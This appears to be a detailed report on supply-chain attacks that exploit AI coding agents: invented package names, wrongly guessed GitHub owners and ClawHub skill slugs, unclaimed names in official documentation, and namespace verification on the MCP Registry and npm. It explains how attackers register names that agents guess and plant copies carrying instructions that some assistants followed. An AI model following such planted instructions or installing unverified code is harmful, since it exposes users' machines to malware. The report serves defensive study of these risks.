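Commercial models had a much lower rate than the overall 19.7%. *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 white paper by Park for the security company Trend Micro, puts the rate at about 5% for commercial models and more than 21.7% for open models. The overall figure is so close to the rate for open models that they must have supplied most of the names. The study behind the 19.7% figure is also dated, although Churchill's headline from August 2026 still states its result in the present tense. All 16 models predate the conference, and the study measured names in code the models wrote, whereas a current agent can search the web or query a registry before it installs anything.

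Park compared how often language models and coding agents invent package names. A language model wrote 100 web development tasks, each combining at least four specialised subjects and asking for the latest Python libraries. Most answers from 11 models contained no invented packages, but a few tasks drew two to four. Park then manually ran the ten tasks with the most errors in coding agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented about half as many names as the models had. Cursor, with added tools for searching the web and reading current documentation, invented fewer still, though it did invent some.

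The halving is only a rough estimate, because tasks picked for their bad results would probably have gone somewhat better on a second attempt anyway. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, Park counts a module from a well-known monitoring project as an invented package. The module is real, but the project's packages on PyPI have longer names. The model's code could therefore have been correct, but a developer who tried to install a package under the module's name would still have used the wrong name.

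### Reported attacks

The evidence that models invent names is much stronger than the evidence that attackers exploit this. The malicious PyPI package `ccxt-mexc-futures`, which Park cites as a real case of slopsquatting, could just as well be ordinary affix-squatting. Its name adds two plausible words to `ccxt`, a genuine library for cryptocurrency trading, and the name alone doesn't show that a model had produced it first.

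Churchill describes a near miss at the software company Softjourn, based on an August 2026 report in The Register. An engineer's coding agent recommended a package that contained malware. Softjourn requires its staff to check such recommendations by hand, and the engineer stopped after finding that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. Churchill says the model invented the name and an attacker then registered it. That order is hard to establish afterwards, because an agent that reads the web could instead have found a malicious package that already existed.

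Invented names can also spread through copying, without a model repeating the error. The security company Aikido found agent skills with an `npx` command for a package that had never existed. People and agents had copied the command from one skill to another, though not into any major project. A researcher registered the name as a harmless placeholder before anyone misused it, and reports no victims.

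### Why models guess who owns a repository

A GitHub address contains the owner's name and the repository's name, but people usually remember only the repository's. If a user tells a coding agent to clone (download a copy of) `quillbank-tools`, the agent has to supply the owner's name.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often models get a project's owner wrong. They selected ten projects created in 2025 that were trending on GitHub, and five famous ones from 2013 to 2018. They asked each of six models 100 times for a command to clone each project, with no search tool available. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

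The models gave a wrong address in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. A model that has seen many links to a repository can reproduce its address. If the project appeared after the model's training data ends, the model still writes something that looks like an address. Consistent with this, the two recent projects that Opus 4.5 always got right were the oldest of the ten, from January and February 2025.

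However, the old projects differ from the recent ones in fame as well as age. Each had more than 180,000 stars on GitHub, far more than the recent ones, and models might also do badly on an obscure repository from 2015. Newer models will probably know these ten projects, but they will have the same difficulty with projects that appear after their own training, so the problem will continue after the measured rates are out of date.

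### Wrong addresses that an attacker could register

A wrong address helps an attacker only if the owner's name in it is available to register. The name was available in 1,602 of 6,000 answers about recent projects (27%), with rates ranging from 2.8% to 58% across projects. Most of the other wrong answers named an existing account unrelated to the project, and some contained a placeholder such as "username".

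An attacker can often predict the free names without querying a model, because models tend to use the project's name as the owner's name, as in `quillbank-tools/quillbank-tools`. This pattern made up 46–47% of the addresses from the GPT models, 15–38% from Gemini and 10–16% from Claude.

In 26 of the 60 combinations, a single address accounted for more than half of the answers. Spira and colleagues conclude that one registration would intercept most requests in each of these cases, but their own tables contradict this for 7 of the 26. In 4, the repeated address was the correct one. In 3 others, Opus 4.5 assigned the project to Anthropic's own GitHub account, which no attacker can register.

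### What a web search changes

Finished products can search before they clone, so Spira and colleagues repeated the test in two of them. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, seldom searched. It produced an address in 287 of 500 runs, and 235 of those addresses (82%) were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four models searched in 59–99% of runs, and their error rates on the same recent projects fell to between 1.5% and 8%. Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of its Cursor runs, and it gave the right address in exactly those runs.

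The team then varied the wording of the request, using three models in Cursor CLI and five recent projects. The 1,381 resulting addresses divide sharply:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a web search first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Without a web search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

Of the addresses, 500 (36%) were wrong. If the models had searched on every request, with the same success rate, about 91 would have been wrong. This is an estimate, because the models decided when to search and may have skipped it for harder requests. The 99.1% figure applies only to projects too new for the models to know. For famous old projects, the models nearly always gave the right address from memory.

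Small differences in wording changed whether a model searched. When the request for one project began with "clone", Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 searched in 94% of runs and Sonnet 4.5 never did. When the user asked the agent to "print a shell command" for cloning the same project, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT-5.2 in none. Users can't be expected to know which wording will make a given model search.

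The error rate also depended on the product's version. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI got this project wrong in 65–75% of runs. The April version got it wrong in 5.6% of runs when the request was a plain "clone", but still in 90% when the request was to "print a shell command", so a rate measured in one version can be out of date within months.

To test the whole attack, the team registered the most common wrong address for the same project and put a harmless copy of the project there. They then asked six coding assistants to clone the project, 20 times in each configuration. The assistants fetched this copy in 7 to 20 of the 20 runs. In tests on their own machine, the team added instructions to the copy that simulated an attack, and the assistants both fetched the copy and followed the instructions in 20–65% of runs. Some followed them immediately, while others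 did so only after an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

### Two ways to get a skill's slug wrong

Users of ClawHub typically ask for a skill by its title, and the agent has to guess the slug to use in the install command, sometimes after a search. Spira and colleagues found two causes of error.

Assistants sometimes drop a word from a skill's slug, for example requesting `quillbank` when asked for `skill-quillbank`. The researchers blame ClawHub's installation guide, which the agent reads with every install request. The word "skill" appears throughout the guide, so the model seems to treat it as filler. The researchers checked this by asking chat models directly, without OpenClaw. None of the models shortened the slug in reply to a plain request when they didn't have the guide, which supports the explanation. But several invented an npm package or a download address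 instead, so removing the guide would replace one error with another.

Titles can also differ from slugs. Suppose a skill called "Quillbank Invoice Assistant" has the slug `qb-invoices`. An assistant is likely to request `quillbank-invoice-assistant`, even if the user copied the title exactly from ClawHub's page. The problem was worst for three skills with Chinese documentation. English searches on ClawHub didn't return the genuine skills in the first ten results, so even a search would not have corrected the mistake.

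The researchers tested the first problem on ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, which had 212,000 installs. They asked the assistant for it ten times with each of four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4). In 38 of the 40 trials, the assistant chose the same unregistered slug. In the other two, it chose an existing skill other than the one requested.

They then tried 14 skills with Sonnet 4.6, seven for each cause. In 127 of 140 trials (90.7%), the assistant chose a slug that an attacker could register, and in the other 13 it chose the correct one. ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two other assistants that use ClawHub, behaved much like OpenClaw. Across three skills and all three assistants, 85 of 90 trials produced a registrable slug.

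The researchers measured these rates on 14 of the more than 56,000 skills in the ClawHub marketplace, choosing skills whose names contained a word that assistants tend to drop or whose titles differed from their slugs. The 90.7% therefore measures how reliably the attack works on a suitable target. It doesn't apply to ClawHub as a whole, where the share of suitable targets is unknown. The team ran every trial by hand, which limited it to ten per skill. Trials of the same skill mostly gave the same result, so the sample is closer to 14 independent observations than to 140.

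The paper is also unclear about whether the slugs were free during the trials. It defines a registrable slug as one that nobody held at the time, but according to its ethics section, the team had registered the slugs for these experiments and filled them with copies of the genuine skills. If the copies were online, an assistant that searched would have found an exact match for its wrong guess. The trials would then show how well a planted skill attracts installations, which is what matters to an attacker, but they would overstate how often assistants choose a slug that doesn't exist yet.

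### Searching before installing

Spira and colleagues recommend building the search into the tool that fetches a repository or skill, so that every fetch requires a search. This is more dependable than letting the model decide whether to search, because how often it does so varies greatly with wording.

A search helps only if the right result comes first. For one recent project that shared its name with others, models gave a wrong address in 47–55% of runs, even when asked a question that normally prompted a search. On ClawHub, the researchers' planted copies of the three Chinese-documented skills scored two to three times as high as the next result, so an agent that installed the top result would have chosen the copy. The install tool should therefore show the user the owner and full identifier of what it found, especially when the result doesn't exactly match the request.

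Checking that a name exists offers little protection because, as Park points out, an invented name passes as soon as an attacker registers it. Churchill proposes an automatic gate that also checks a package's age, downloads and signature, and holds new packages for a person to review. Such a gate would have stopped the package at Softjourn. It would do less against an attacker who registers a name and waits a few months, and download counts are easy to inflate. A list of approved packages is stronger, because an invented name returns nothing, but someone has to maintain the list.

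A model doesn't have to guess which tool a user means if the user gives an exact identifier, such as `@quillbank/payments`. Registries can encourage this by showing a complete install command beside each title. But people will still recommend tools to each other by title, and an agent that looks for a tool by itself has to find the identifier somewhere. The obvious place is the vendor's documentation.

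### Unclaimed names in official documentation

In August 2026, the security researcher Alon Hertz reported that official documentation can contain install commands for names that nobody owns. He examined `llms.txt` files, which websites publish to guide language models and agents. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) describes the format as a summary of the site followed by annotated links to its important pages. A plugin had generated two-thirds of the 584,107 files in that archive, so many site owners have probably never read theirs closely.

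Hertz started from about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 files from 6,214 working domains, according to 三村 (2026) in the Japanese report *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*. Their setup instructions included more than 237 package names, domains and subdomains that a stranger could have claimed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives the number of files as 8,265 and the number of sites with unclaimed names as 120. That is about 2% of the working domains.

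TechRadar lists several possible causes, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and text that a model made up. Another cause is specific to `npx`. An npm package can provide a command whose name differs from the package's name. Suppose `@quillbank/tools` provides a command called `qb-check`, and the documentation tells users to run `npx qb-check`. This works for anyone who has already installed the package, but otherwise `npx` looks on npm for a package called `qb-check`, which could belong to anyone.

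三村 reports that an attacker had already exploited such a gap at Clerk, a company that provides login services, by registering an npm package with the same name as a command from one of Clerk's tools. When installed, the package sent information about the user's computer to an outside server. Clerk has since corrected its documentation to name the full package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`. The Clerk case is firmer evidence of a malicious registration than the Softjourn case, although the name came from a real command and was not invented by a model. It is unclear whether any agent installed the package.

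Hertz registered some of the other unclaimed package names and published harmless packages that reported each installation to him. The first report came within four minutes of publication, from what he identified as the network of a Fortune 500 company, and one from a second such company followed within the hour. TechRadar mentions "a few dozen more" after that. As in Tschacher's experiment, some of these reports may have come from security scanners. An installation that quick fits a scanner at least as well as a developer's agent. Hertz has not named the companies because they are still fixing the problem, so outsiders can't check where the reports came from.

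In his tests with agents, he used five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents, and some tasks mentioned only the vendor's name. In some cases, the agent found the official documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package named there. TechRadar reports that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes all did this.

Searching first would not have prevented these installations, because the agents did look for instructions, found the right website and copied the name correctly. To catch the error, an agent would have to check whether the package in the registry belongs to the company whose documentation mentions it. Companies can also run every command in their documentation on a clean computer, where a missing package causes an error and a stranger's package shows an unfamiliar owner.

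### Reserved and globally unique names

A registry can reserve the incorrect names that models are likely to produce and redirect them to the genuine tool. ClawHub could generate many of these names from its skills' titles without testing any models.

Redirects become risky when several skills share a title. One of the ClawHub searches in Spira and colleagues' paper returned three different skills called "Stock Screener", and an alias based on that title could lead to only one of them. Returning the list of candidates without installing anything would be safer. Slugs with a dropped word are also a problem, because the remainder is often an ordinary word that an honest developer might want to use.

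Reserving names on GitHub would take more ongoing work. For the ten recent projects, the models produced 1,616 different addresses. Only 18 of the registrable ones came from two or more models, so reserving those would be easy. The other registrable addresses each came from only one model, and the list would need updating for every new model and trending project. A project's owner can help by registering the most obvious wrong account name.

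Spira and colleagues also suggest making repository names globally unique. GitHub could remove owner names from addresses, or keep them but forbid reusing a repository name. Either rule would help with requests such as "clone `quillbank-tools`", because only one repository could have that name.

A ban on reusing short names would be very disruptive, since owner names exist to let unrelated people use the same short name. If Quillbank had a repository called `payments`, no other company on GitHub could have one. Developers would also have to rename every fork, since forks normally keep the original project's name. And, as on PyPI and npm, an attacker who registered `payments` first could keep Quillbank from using it.

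Global uniqueness also wouldn't stop models from inventing names. Every project name on PyPI is already unique, and models still recommended Python packages that didn't exist. The ClawHub errors were in the slug itself, so a rule against reusing existing names wouldn't have prevented them either. Uniqueness ensures that a correct name leads to one place, but an invented name is still available because no existing tool uses it. Removing owner names would also remove the part of an address that can show who published a tool.

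More narrowly, GitHub could review new accounts named after someone else's trending project. That would address the most predictable error without changing how everyone names repositories.

### Who is responsible

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and projects involved, and most replied between February and May 2026. GitHub replied that the attack posed no security risk on its platform. It said that anyone may create a repository under an available name, and that the danger comes from models' errors and from agents that trust what they download.

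Anthropic closed the report because it concerned a model's output in other companies' products. Its bug bounty programme excludes hallucinations and dependency hijacking. It referred the researchers to a separate address for problems with model behaviour, but they had received no reply when they wrote the paper.

OpenClaw also considered the report out of scope. Under its security policy, whoever runs the agent is a trusted operator, and installing a skill means trusting whatever it does afterward. This is reasonable when a person chose the skill, but it fits these experiments poorly because the user asked for one skill and the assistant installed another.

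ClawHub replied ten days after OpenClaw and was more receptive. It agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk for agents, but distinguished an assistant choosing the wrong slug from the marketplace's own checks failing. It argued that registering a slug would not be enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans skills and blocks malicious ones. The experiments did not test this claim, since the researchers added the harmful content only on their own machine. In Koc and colleagues' data, the scanners had missed about a quarter of the skills classed as malicious, which gives reason to doubt ClawHub's argument.

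ClawHub said it was considering reserved aliases for high-risk names, stricter checks on slugs close to existing ones, and an install process that first looks up a skill's details. These are sensible first steps, because ClawHub knows every skill's title and slug and wrote the guide that apparently causes words to disappear.

Some of the refusals decided only whether a report qualified for a reward, so the company could still fix the problem. Among the makers of coding assistants, Google filed a bug with its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. Cursor rejected the report as ineligible, although the April version of its command-line agent already searched far more often than the January version. The makers of these assistants can do the most about wrong repository owners because their software has both the user's request and the address the model wrote, and can compare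 the two before downloading anything.

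## Tying tool names to verified owners

Checking an address before downloading from it helps only if the coding assistant can tell who owns that address. Registries can make this easier by putting the publisher's identity in each tool's name and checking that identity before they accept the tool.

On the package registry npm, only authorised members of an organisation can publish under its scope, as Underhill explains in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (2026). But npm gives a scope to whoever first opens an account with that name, so `@quillbank` may never have belonged to the real company. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, lets an owner apply to reserve a prefix such as `Quillbank.`. If staff approve, NuGet puts a tick beside the owner's packages and refuses new packages with that prefix from anyone else. Other people's existing packages with that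 prefix keep their names but get no tick.

Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires names that begin with a reversed domain, such as `com.quillbank`. To use that prefix, a publisher must add a code to the domain's records in the domain name system (DNS), which only someone with control of the domain can do. An npm scope shows only that two packages come from the same account, whereas Maven Central's check links the name to a domain outside the registry, and no one has to judge who deserves the name. The official MCP Registry uses nearly the same method.

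### Publishing on the official MCP Registry

The registry was still in preview at the end of November 2026, more than a year after it opened. The Model Context Protocol project warns that it may make breaking changes or reset the data before the full release. The project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*).

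Suppose Quillbank wants to list its server as `com.quillbank/payments`. It goes through four steps:

1. It makes the server publicly available, either as a package on a registry such as npm or as a remote service. The MCP Registry doesn't accept servers on private networks.
2. It adds an `mcpName` setting to the npm package, with the value `com.quillbank/payments`.
3. It logs in with the registry's publishing program and proves that it controls a GitHub account or a domain.
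4. It submits `server.json`, a file with the server's name, version and location. The registry accepts the file only if the name begins with the namespace from step 3 and matches the name inside the package.

The login method determines the namespace. Someone who logs in to GitHub as `alice` can publish under `io.github.alice/`. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name. Previously, any member could publish or overwrite servers in the organisation's name. Because the registry's interactive login can't read people's roles in an organisation, owners currently have to publish through GitHub Actions (GitHub's automated build service) or with a special access token.

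A publisher who wants to use a domain creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a DNS record or in a file at a fixed address on the company's website. The publishing program signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. The DNS method covers a domain and its subdomains, while the website method covers only the domain, according to the registry's code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

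Checking ownership through DNS records can give different people the power to publish than checking it through a file on the website. Usually only a few employees can edit a company's DNS records, but an outside web agency may be able to add a file to its website. With DNS, the registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's records, so a former contractor who still has a key could publish until someone deletes that key's record.

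### What the package check proves

Without the check in step 4, a stranger could list Quillbank's genuine package as their own, gain users and later point the entry to different code. The registry prevents this by looking for the entry's name inside the package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* lists the equivalents of `mcpName` for other kinds of package. Packages on PyPI, NuGet and crates.io need a line in their README file, and Docker images need a label.

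MCPB files, ready-to-run bundles that developers attach to GitHub or GitLab releases, are an exception. The file's address must contain the letters "mcp", and the entry must include a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. Neither requirement shows that the publisher made the file, so a stranger could list Quillbank's genuine bundle. The hash would, however, stop anyone from swapping the file without submitting a new version. The registry relies on the user's application to compare the hash with the file.

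A remote server has no package to mark. Its address must instead be on the verified domain, according to the software company StackOne.

The check does not stop someone from publishing a copy of another company's tool under their own account. The publisher of the malicious `postmark-mcp` controlled his own npm package, so he could have added an `mcpName` setting and listed the package under his own GitHub account. The registry would have correctly confirmed that one person controlled both the entry and the package, but users would still have had to notice that this person was not Postmark.

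### What the registry removes

The registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy or insecure, or that do the same thing as others. The Model Context Protocol project tells users of the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", and relies on package registries and other directories to examine servers more closely.

The listed reasons for removal do not include impersonation. A lookalike that copies another server's code could count as a copyright violation, and dozens of copies could count as spam. But a harmless lookalike with original code would probably stay. By contrast, npm's dispute policy at least lets a company complain about a confusing name.

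When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted, but its description remains available through the registry's API. Directories that copy the data must then remove the server themselves. A directory that only fetches new entries could keep listing malware long after the official registry removed it. Publishers can't delete their own entries or change a published version, but they can add a newer version.

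### Four attacks on the invented company

None of the registry's published rules compares a new name with existing ones. Suppose Quillbank owns `quillbank.com`, has the GitHub account `quillbank` and has listed its server as `com.quillbank/payments`. An attacker could try four things:

| Attack | Resulting name | Outcome | Sign of the impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled tool under the attacker's own account | `io.github.stranger/quilbank-mcp` | Accepted | The account name |
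| Lookalike domain | `com.quilbank/payments` | Accepted | One missing letter |
| Lookalike GitHub account | `io.github.quillbank-dev/payments` | Accepted | An added word |
| Quillbank's own domain after it lapses | `com.quillbank/payments` | Probably accepted | None |

The first attacker doesn't need the misspelling, because `io.github.stranger/quillbank-mcp` is also available. The full name shows who published the server, so a careful reader is more likely to notice the impersonation than on a registry with flat names.

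The next two attacks use verification to mislead the reader. An attacker can register a misspelled domain, such as `quilbank.com`, and the registry will correctly confirm that the attacker controls it. The attacker could also register the exact company name with another ending, such as `quillbank.dev`, and publish as `dev.quillbank/payments`. Few companies can afford to buy every variation of their domain. However, a lookalike domain costs the attacker money, while a GitHub account is free.

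A lapsed domain is the most serious case. If Quillbank forgets to renew `quillbank.com` and a stranger buys it, the stranger can add a new public key to its DNS records and log in. The stranger then publishes an npm package with the matching `mcpName` and submits a new version of `com.quillbank/payments` that points to it. Older versions still point to Quillbank's package, but anyone who installs the newest version gets the stranger's code. If Quillbank's server was a remote service on that domain, the stranger wouldn't need to publish anything, because the existing entry would already lead to a machine the stranger controls.

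The published rules include no check for a change of owner. GitHub usernames can also change hands. Li and Gao found hundreds of reclaimable accounts.

The rules block the most direct attack. As long as Quillbank keeps its domain and GitHub account, nobody else can publish under `com.quillbank/` or `io.github.quillbank/`. A company could therefore set its employees' agents to accept Quillbank tools only from `com.quillbank/`, which would stop the first three attacks in the table but not the fourth.

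Verified namespaces also help when a model gets the namespace right but the rest of the name wrong. If an agent requests `com.quillbank/invoices` and no such server exists, the request fails, because only Quillbank can register names under `com.quillbank`. But if the agent guesses a GitHub account name as the namespace and Quillbank doesn't own that account, a stranger could have registered the server it requests.

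### When a directory hides the namespace

Most people will never use the official registry directly. The Model Context Protocol project intends it to supply data to other directories, which add ratings or choose what to include, and tells makers of host applications to use those directories instead. The protection therefore depends on what those directories show.

A directory that displays only the part after the slash would list `com.quillbank/payments` and `io.github.stranger/payments` as two servers called "payments". This would hide the only part of the name that anyone checked, since publishers freely choose what comes after the slash. The same happens if the directory shows only a title and a logo, or gives each server a new slug. An agent searching the directory would have the same problem as a person unless the search results include the full name.

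A "verified" badge can also mislead. If a directory gives one to every publisher who has proved control of a domain, `com.quilbank/payments` will qualify, even though "quilbank" is a misspelling of "quillbank". A directory would help users more by displaying the domain itself, as in "published by quillbank.com", and using the complete name in the install command.

### Official-looking plugins on ClawHub

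ClawHub offers both skills and plugins for agents. In June 2026, researchers at Manifold Security found 23 plugins that could run code and had names beginning with `@openclaw/` or `@clawhub/` but belonged to unrelated accounts. One was `@openclaw/security-gate`, which sounds like an official safety feature. Underhill reports that Manifold reviewed all 23 by hand and found no malicious code.

ClawHub had 1,508 plugins at the time, and 557 of them (37%) had a scope. The 23 were about 4% of the scoped plugins. The count covers only the registry's own two brands, so it doesn't show how many plugins had another company's name as their scope. Some of the publishers may have meant no harm, since a developer could easily have taken `@openclaw/` to mean "for OpenClaw" instead of "by OpenClaw".

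OpenClaw's written rules already required a plugin's scope to match the account that published it, but ClawHub didn't enforce this consistently. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for their owners across all packages already published. Enforcing a rule only on new uploads leaves older violations online, and users can't tell which plugins predate the check. NuGet also leaves older packages in place when it reserves a prefix, but it marks the owner's packages with a tick.

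Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June, and ClawHub had unlisted all 23 by 19 June, according to HEAL Security. Unlisting a plugin doesn't remove it from computers that already have it. A registry can find such cases itself with a single database query that compares each plugin's scope with the account that owns the plugin.

#### Claiming a namespace

ClawHub now has a procedure for companies and projects whose name is held by someone else. According to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, the claimant fills in a public GitHub form and explains what each piece of evidence proves. Suitable evidence includes control of the company's domain, the history of its GitHub account, trademarks, and control of the same scope on a registry such as npm or PyPI. Claimants who need to show confidential documents can ask for a private channel.

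Staff can transfer the name, reserve it, rename or hide the disputed tool, or redirect the name to another tool. They can also ask for more proof or decline the claim. They consider the evidence, existing use, security and the effect on users, so even a well-supported claim may not lead to a transfer. The procedure covers account names, scopes and the slugs of single skills, and it also applies when an inactive owner is blocking the rightful one.

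Some of the evidence ClawHub accepts is weak. If a stranger was the first to register `@quillbank` on npm, that scope could support the stranger's claim on ClawHub. Proof of domain ownership is harder to obtain dishonestly. The MCP Registry requires that proof, or a GitHub login, before anyone can publish, whereas ClawHub's staff consider it only after someone complains. But ClawHub's staff can handle cases that an automatic check can't, such as a lookalike domain or a project that has changed its name.

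### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security described a flaw in npm's trusted publishing feature, which arose because npm had tied a publisher's identity to a name that could pass to someone else. npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025 so that developers no longer had to store long-lived passwords or access tokens for publishing. At launch, developers specified which GitHub account, repository and workflow file could publish a package, according to GitHub (2025). A workflow file contains instructions for building and releasing software automatically. When the workflow runs, GitHub sends npm a signed statement identifying its repository, and npm grants permission to publish that lasts only minutes.

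GitHub gives every account and repository a permanent number, which stays the same if the owner changes the name, and includes these numbers in the signed statement. npm checked only the names. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how an attacker could exploit this:

1. A developer authorises the repository `quillbank/tools` to publish a package.
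2. The developer later renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which frees the old name.
3. The attacker creates a new repository called `quillbank/tools`, after taking over the account name if necessary.
4. The attacker adds a workflow file with the expected filename and runs it.
5. npm recognises the name and lets the attacker publish a new version of the package.

The attacker doesn't have to steal anything or deceive users. As Bloom researcher Golan Myers put it, "when the owner moves out, whoever moves in gets the key." Existing users of the package could receive the malicious version as an ordinary update.

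The flaw applied only if the authorised repository had never published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). This could happen if a developer set up trusted publishing but kept releasing versions the old way. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred per package, and some of these downloads will be automated, as with other npm counts. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package, and Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used it against others.

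Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. The fix came on 2 October. An authorisation now expires unless the repository publishes successfully within 48 hours. According to npm, the first successful release ties the authorisation to the repository's "immutable identity", so a later repository with the same name no longer qualifies. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement is unclear on whether this also covers repositories that had published before the change.

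PyPI's *Security model and considerations* acknowledges that PyPI protects against the reuse of GitHub account names but not GitLab ones. If someone deletes a GitLab account and a stranger registers the same name, PyPI will still accept the stranger as the trusted publisher. This risk was foreseeable, since npm asks developers who use CircleCI, a build service, for permanent IDs instead of names.

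The MCP Registry could store the permanent ID number of each publisher's GitHub account and refuse a login if a known username comes with a different number. Domains have no such number, but their registration dates are usually public. If a domain's current registration began after a server listed under it first appeared in the registry, and the publisher's key is also new, the registry could hold the server's next version for review.

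Agents make a hijacked package more dangerous because they install so many packages. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. These estimates come from Bloom's customers, who may not be typical. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, an article contributed to The Next Web, that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The package was not necessarily malicious, but an agent would have been affected if someone had hijacked it.

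### Signed provenance and behaviour

Provenance is a signed record of which repository a package came from and how the publisher built it. npm creates this record automatically when someone uses trusted publishing with GitHub or GitLab to publish a public package from a public repository. Provenance can help expose a copy. If Quillbank's package normally comes from `quillbank/tools`, provenance that lists a stranger's repository is a clear warning, and a program can check for this mismatch before installation.

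However, provenance would not have revealed the attack that Bloom described. The malicious version would have had a valid record naming the attacker's repository, and that repository would have had the name users expected.

In September 2026, an attacker published malware with valid provenance in the npm package for a real MCP server, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. The attacker could already change the code in the project's GitHub repository, although the security company CloudSEK couldn't establish how. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the attacker altered the release workflow to publish without approval. GitHub then built the malicious version in the normal way, so it would have passed npm's signature check.

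The malicious version was the latest release for just under 36 minutes. It ran when someone started the MCP server, not on installation. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker compromised any organisation. According to CloudSEK, provenance can confirm where an artefact was built but not whether its source was honest.

npm offers a setting that would have made this attack harder. A developer can let the workflow prepare a release but not publish it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Since 3 September 2026, new authorisations have allowed only this unless the developer also permits direct publishing. The personal blog Arrange Act Assert describes another attack in which npm showed valid provenance for every malicious version, and recommends limiting publication to an approved branch of the repository.

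Even when the right person approves a release, verified identity does not show what the software does. PyPI likewise says that trusted publishing does not show that code is safe or that its author is trustworthy. A publisher with a genuine domain can still add a malicious line like the one in `postmark-mcp`. A remote server, like an Alexa skill, can also change without a new version in the registry.

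Verified identity is still useful after someone discovers an attack. The registry can find the publisher's other tools and block the namespace, and returning under a new name costs more if the publisher needs a new domain rather than another free account. Verification also lets people rely on a company's existing reputation. For an unknown developer, it shows only that the same person or group controlled the name each time.

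### Curated catalogues

Some directories list only selected tools. GitHub's MCP catalogue selects them using information about repositories, according to the software company Augment Code. The security company Stacklok publishes detailed criteria for its catalogue, ToolHive. Stacklok combines automated checks with manual review, sets minimum levels for measures such as GitHub stars and the number of maintainers, and labels servers as verified or experimental.

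Curation reduces coverage. A new server from a small company may be genuine but have few stars, and ToolHive accepts only open-source licences, which seems to exclude most commercial servers. Users who can't find a tool in the catalogue may look for it in an open directory, where they lose the catalogue's protection.

Reviews also take time, but some delay is useful. The malicious `postmark-mcp` stayed on npm for about ten days, so a catalogue that waited two weeks before listing a new package would never have included it. Waiting doesn't catch every attack, since the copied Paperclip skills stayed online for three weeks after they turned malicious. A reviewer who examined only the original, clean version would have approved them. Approval should therefore apply to one exact version, with another check before each update.

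Gatekeeping is harder to assess. A catalogue's operator decides what counts as a good server and may have its own products to promote. Requiring many stars favours developers who are already well known, and it measures popularity rather than identity. A stranger's popular server for HubSpot might meet the requirement before HubSpot's own server does. Attackers can copy or inflate signs of popularity, so a catalogue that relies on these signs needs to check the publisher's identity separately.

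The two approaches work best together. An open registry can verify who controls each name, and a catalogue's operator can then choose among the servers whose publishers they recognise. When Model Context Protocol's maintainers launched the registry, they expected companies with strict security requirements to build private catalogues from its data. A company that approves 30 servers for its employees can check each one properly, which would be impossible for a public directory with thousands.

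### Agent name services

Several groups have proposed name services for AI agents. The best known, the Agent Name Service from 2025, would work much like DNS. An agent would look up another agent by name and receive its address and a certificate, a signed document that links the name to a cryptographic key. The first agent could then confirm that it had reached the holder of that key.

*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) makes agent identity a priority for the MCP project, meaning a way for servers to recognise the agents that contact them. This would protect servers from unknown callers, but it wouldn't tell an agent whether a server is genuine.

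Server Cards, another part of the project, are more relevant to impersonation. They would be descriptions of MCP servers, published at standard web addresses, that software could read before connecting. If Quillbank published one at `quillbank.com`, an agent that knew the company's website could find the right server without searching a directory.

A Server Card or a certificate would still depend on the agent starting from the right name. The owner of `quilbank.com` could publish a card too, and could probably get a certificate for that domain. To avoid such lookalikes, the user or the agent needs a trustworthy source for the company's address, such as an existing contract or account with the company. Even if the agent has the right name, anyone who bought `quillbank.com` after it lapsed could replace the genuine card. A name service can limit this risk by giving certificates short lifetimes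 and checking for a change of owner before renewing them.
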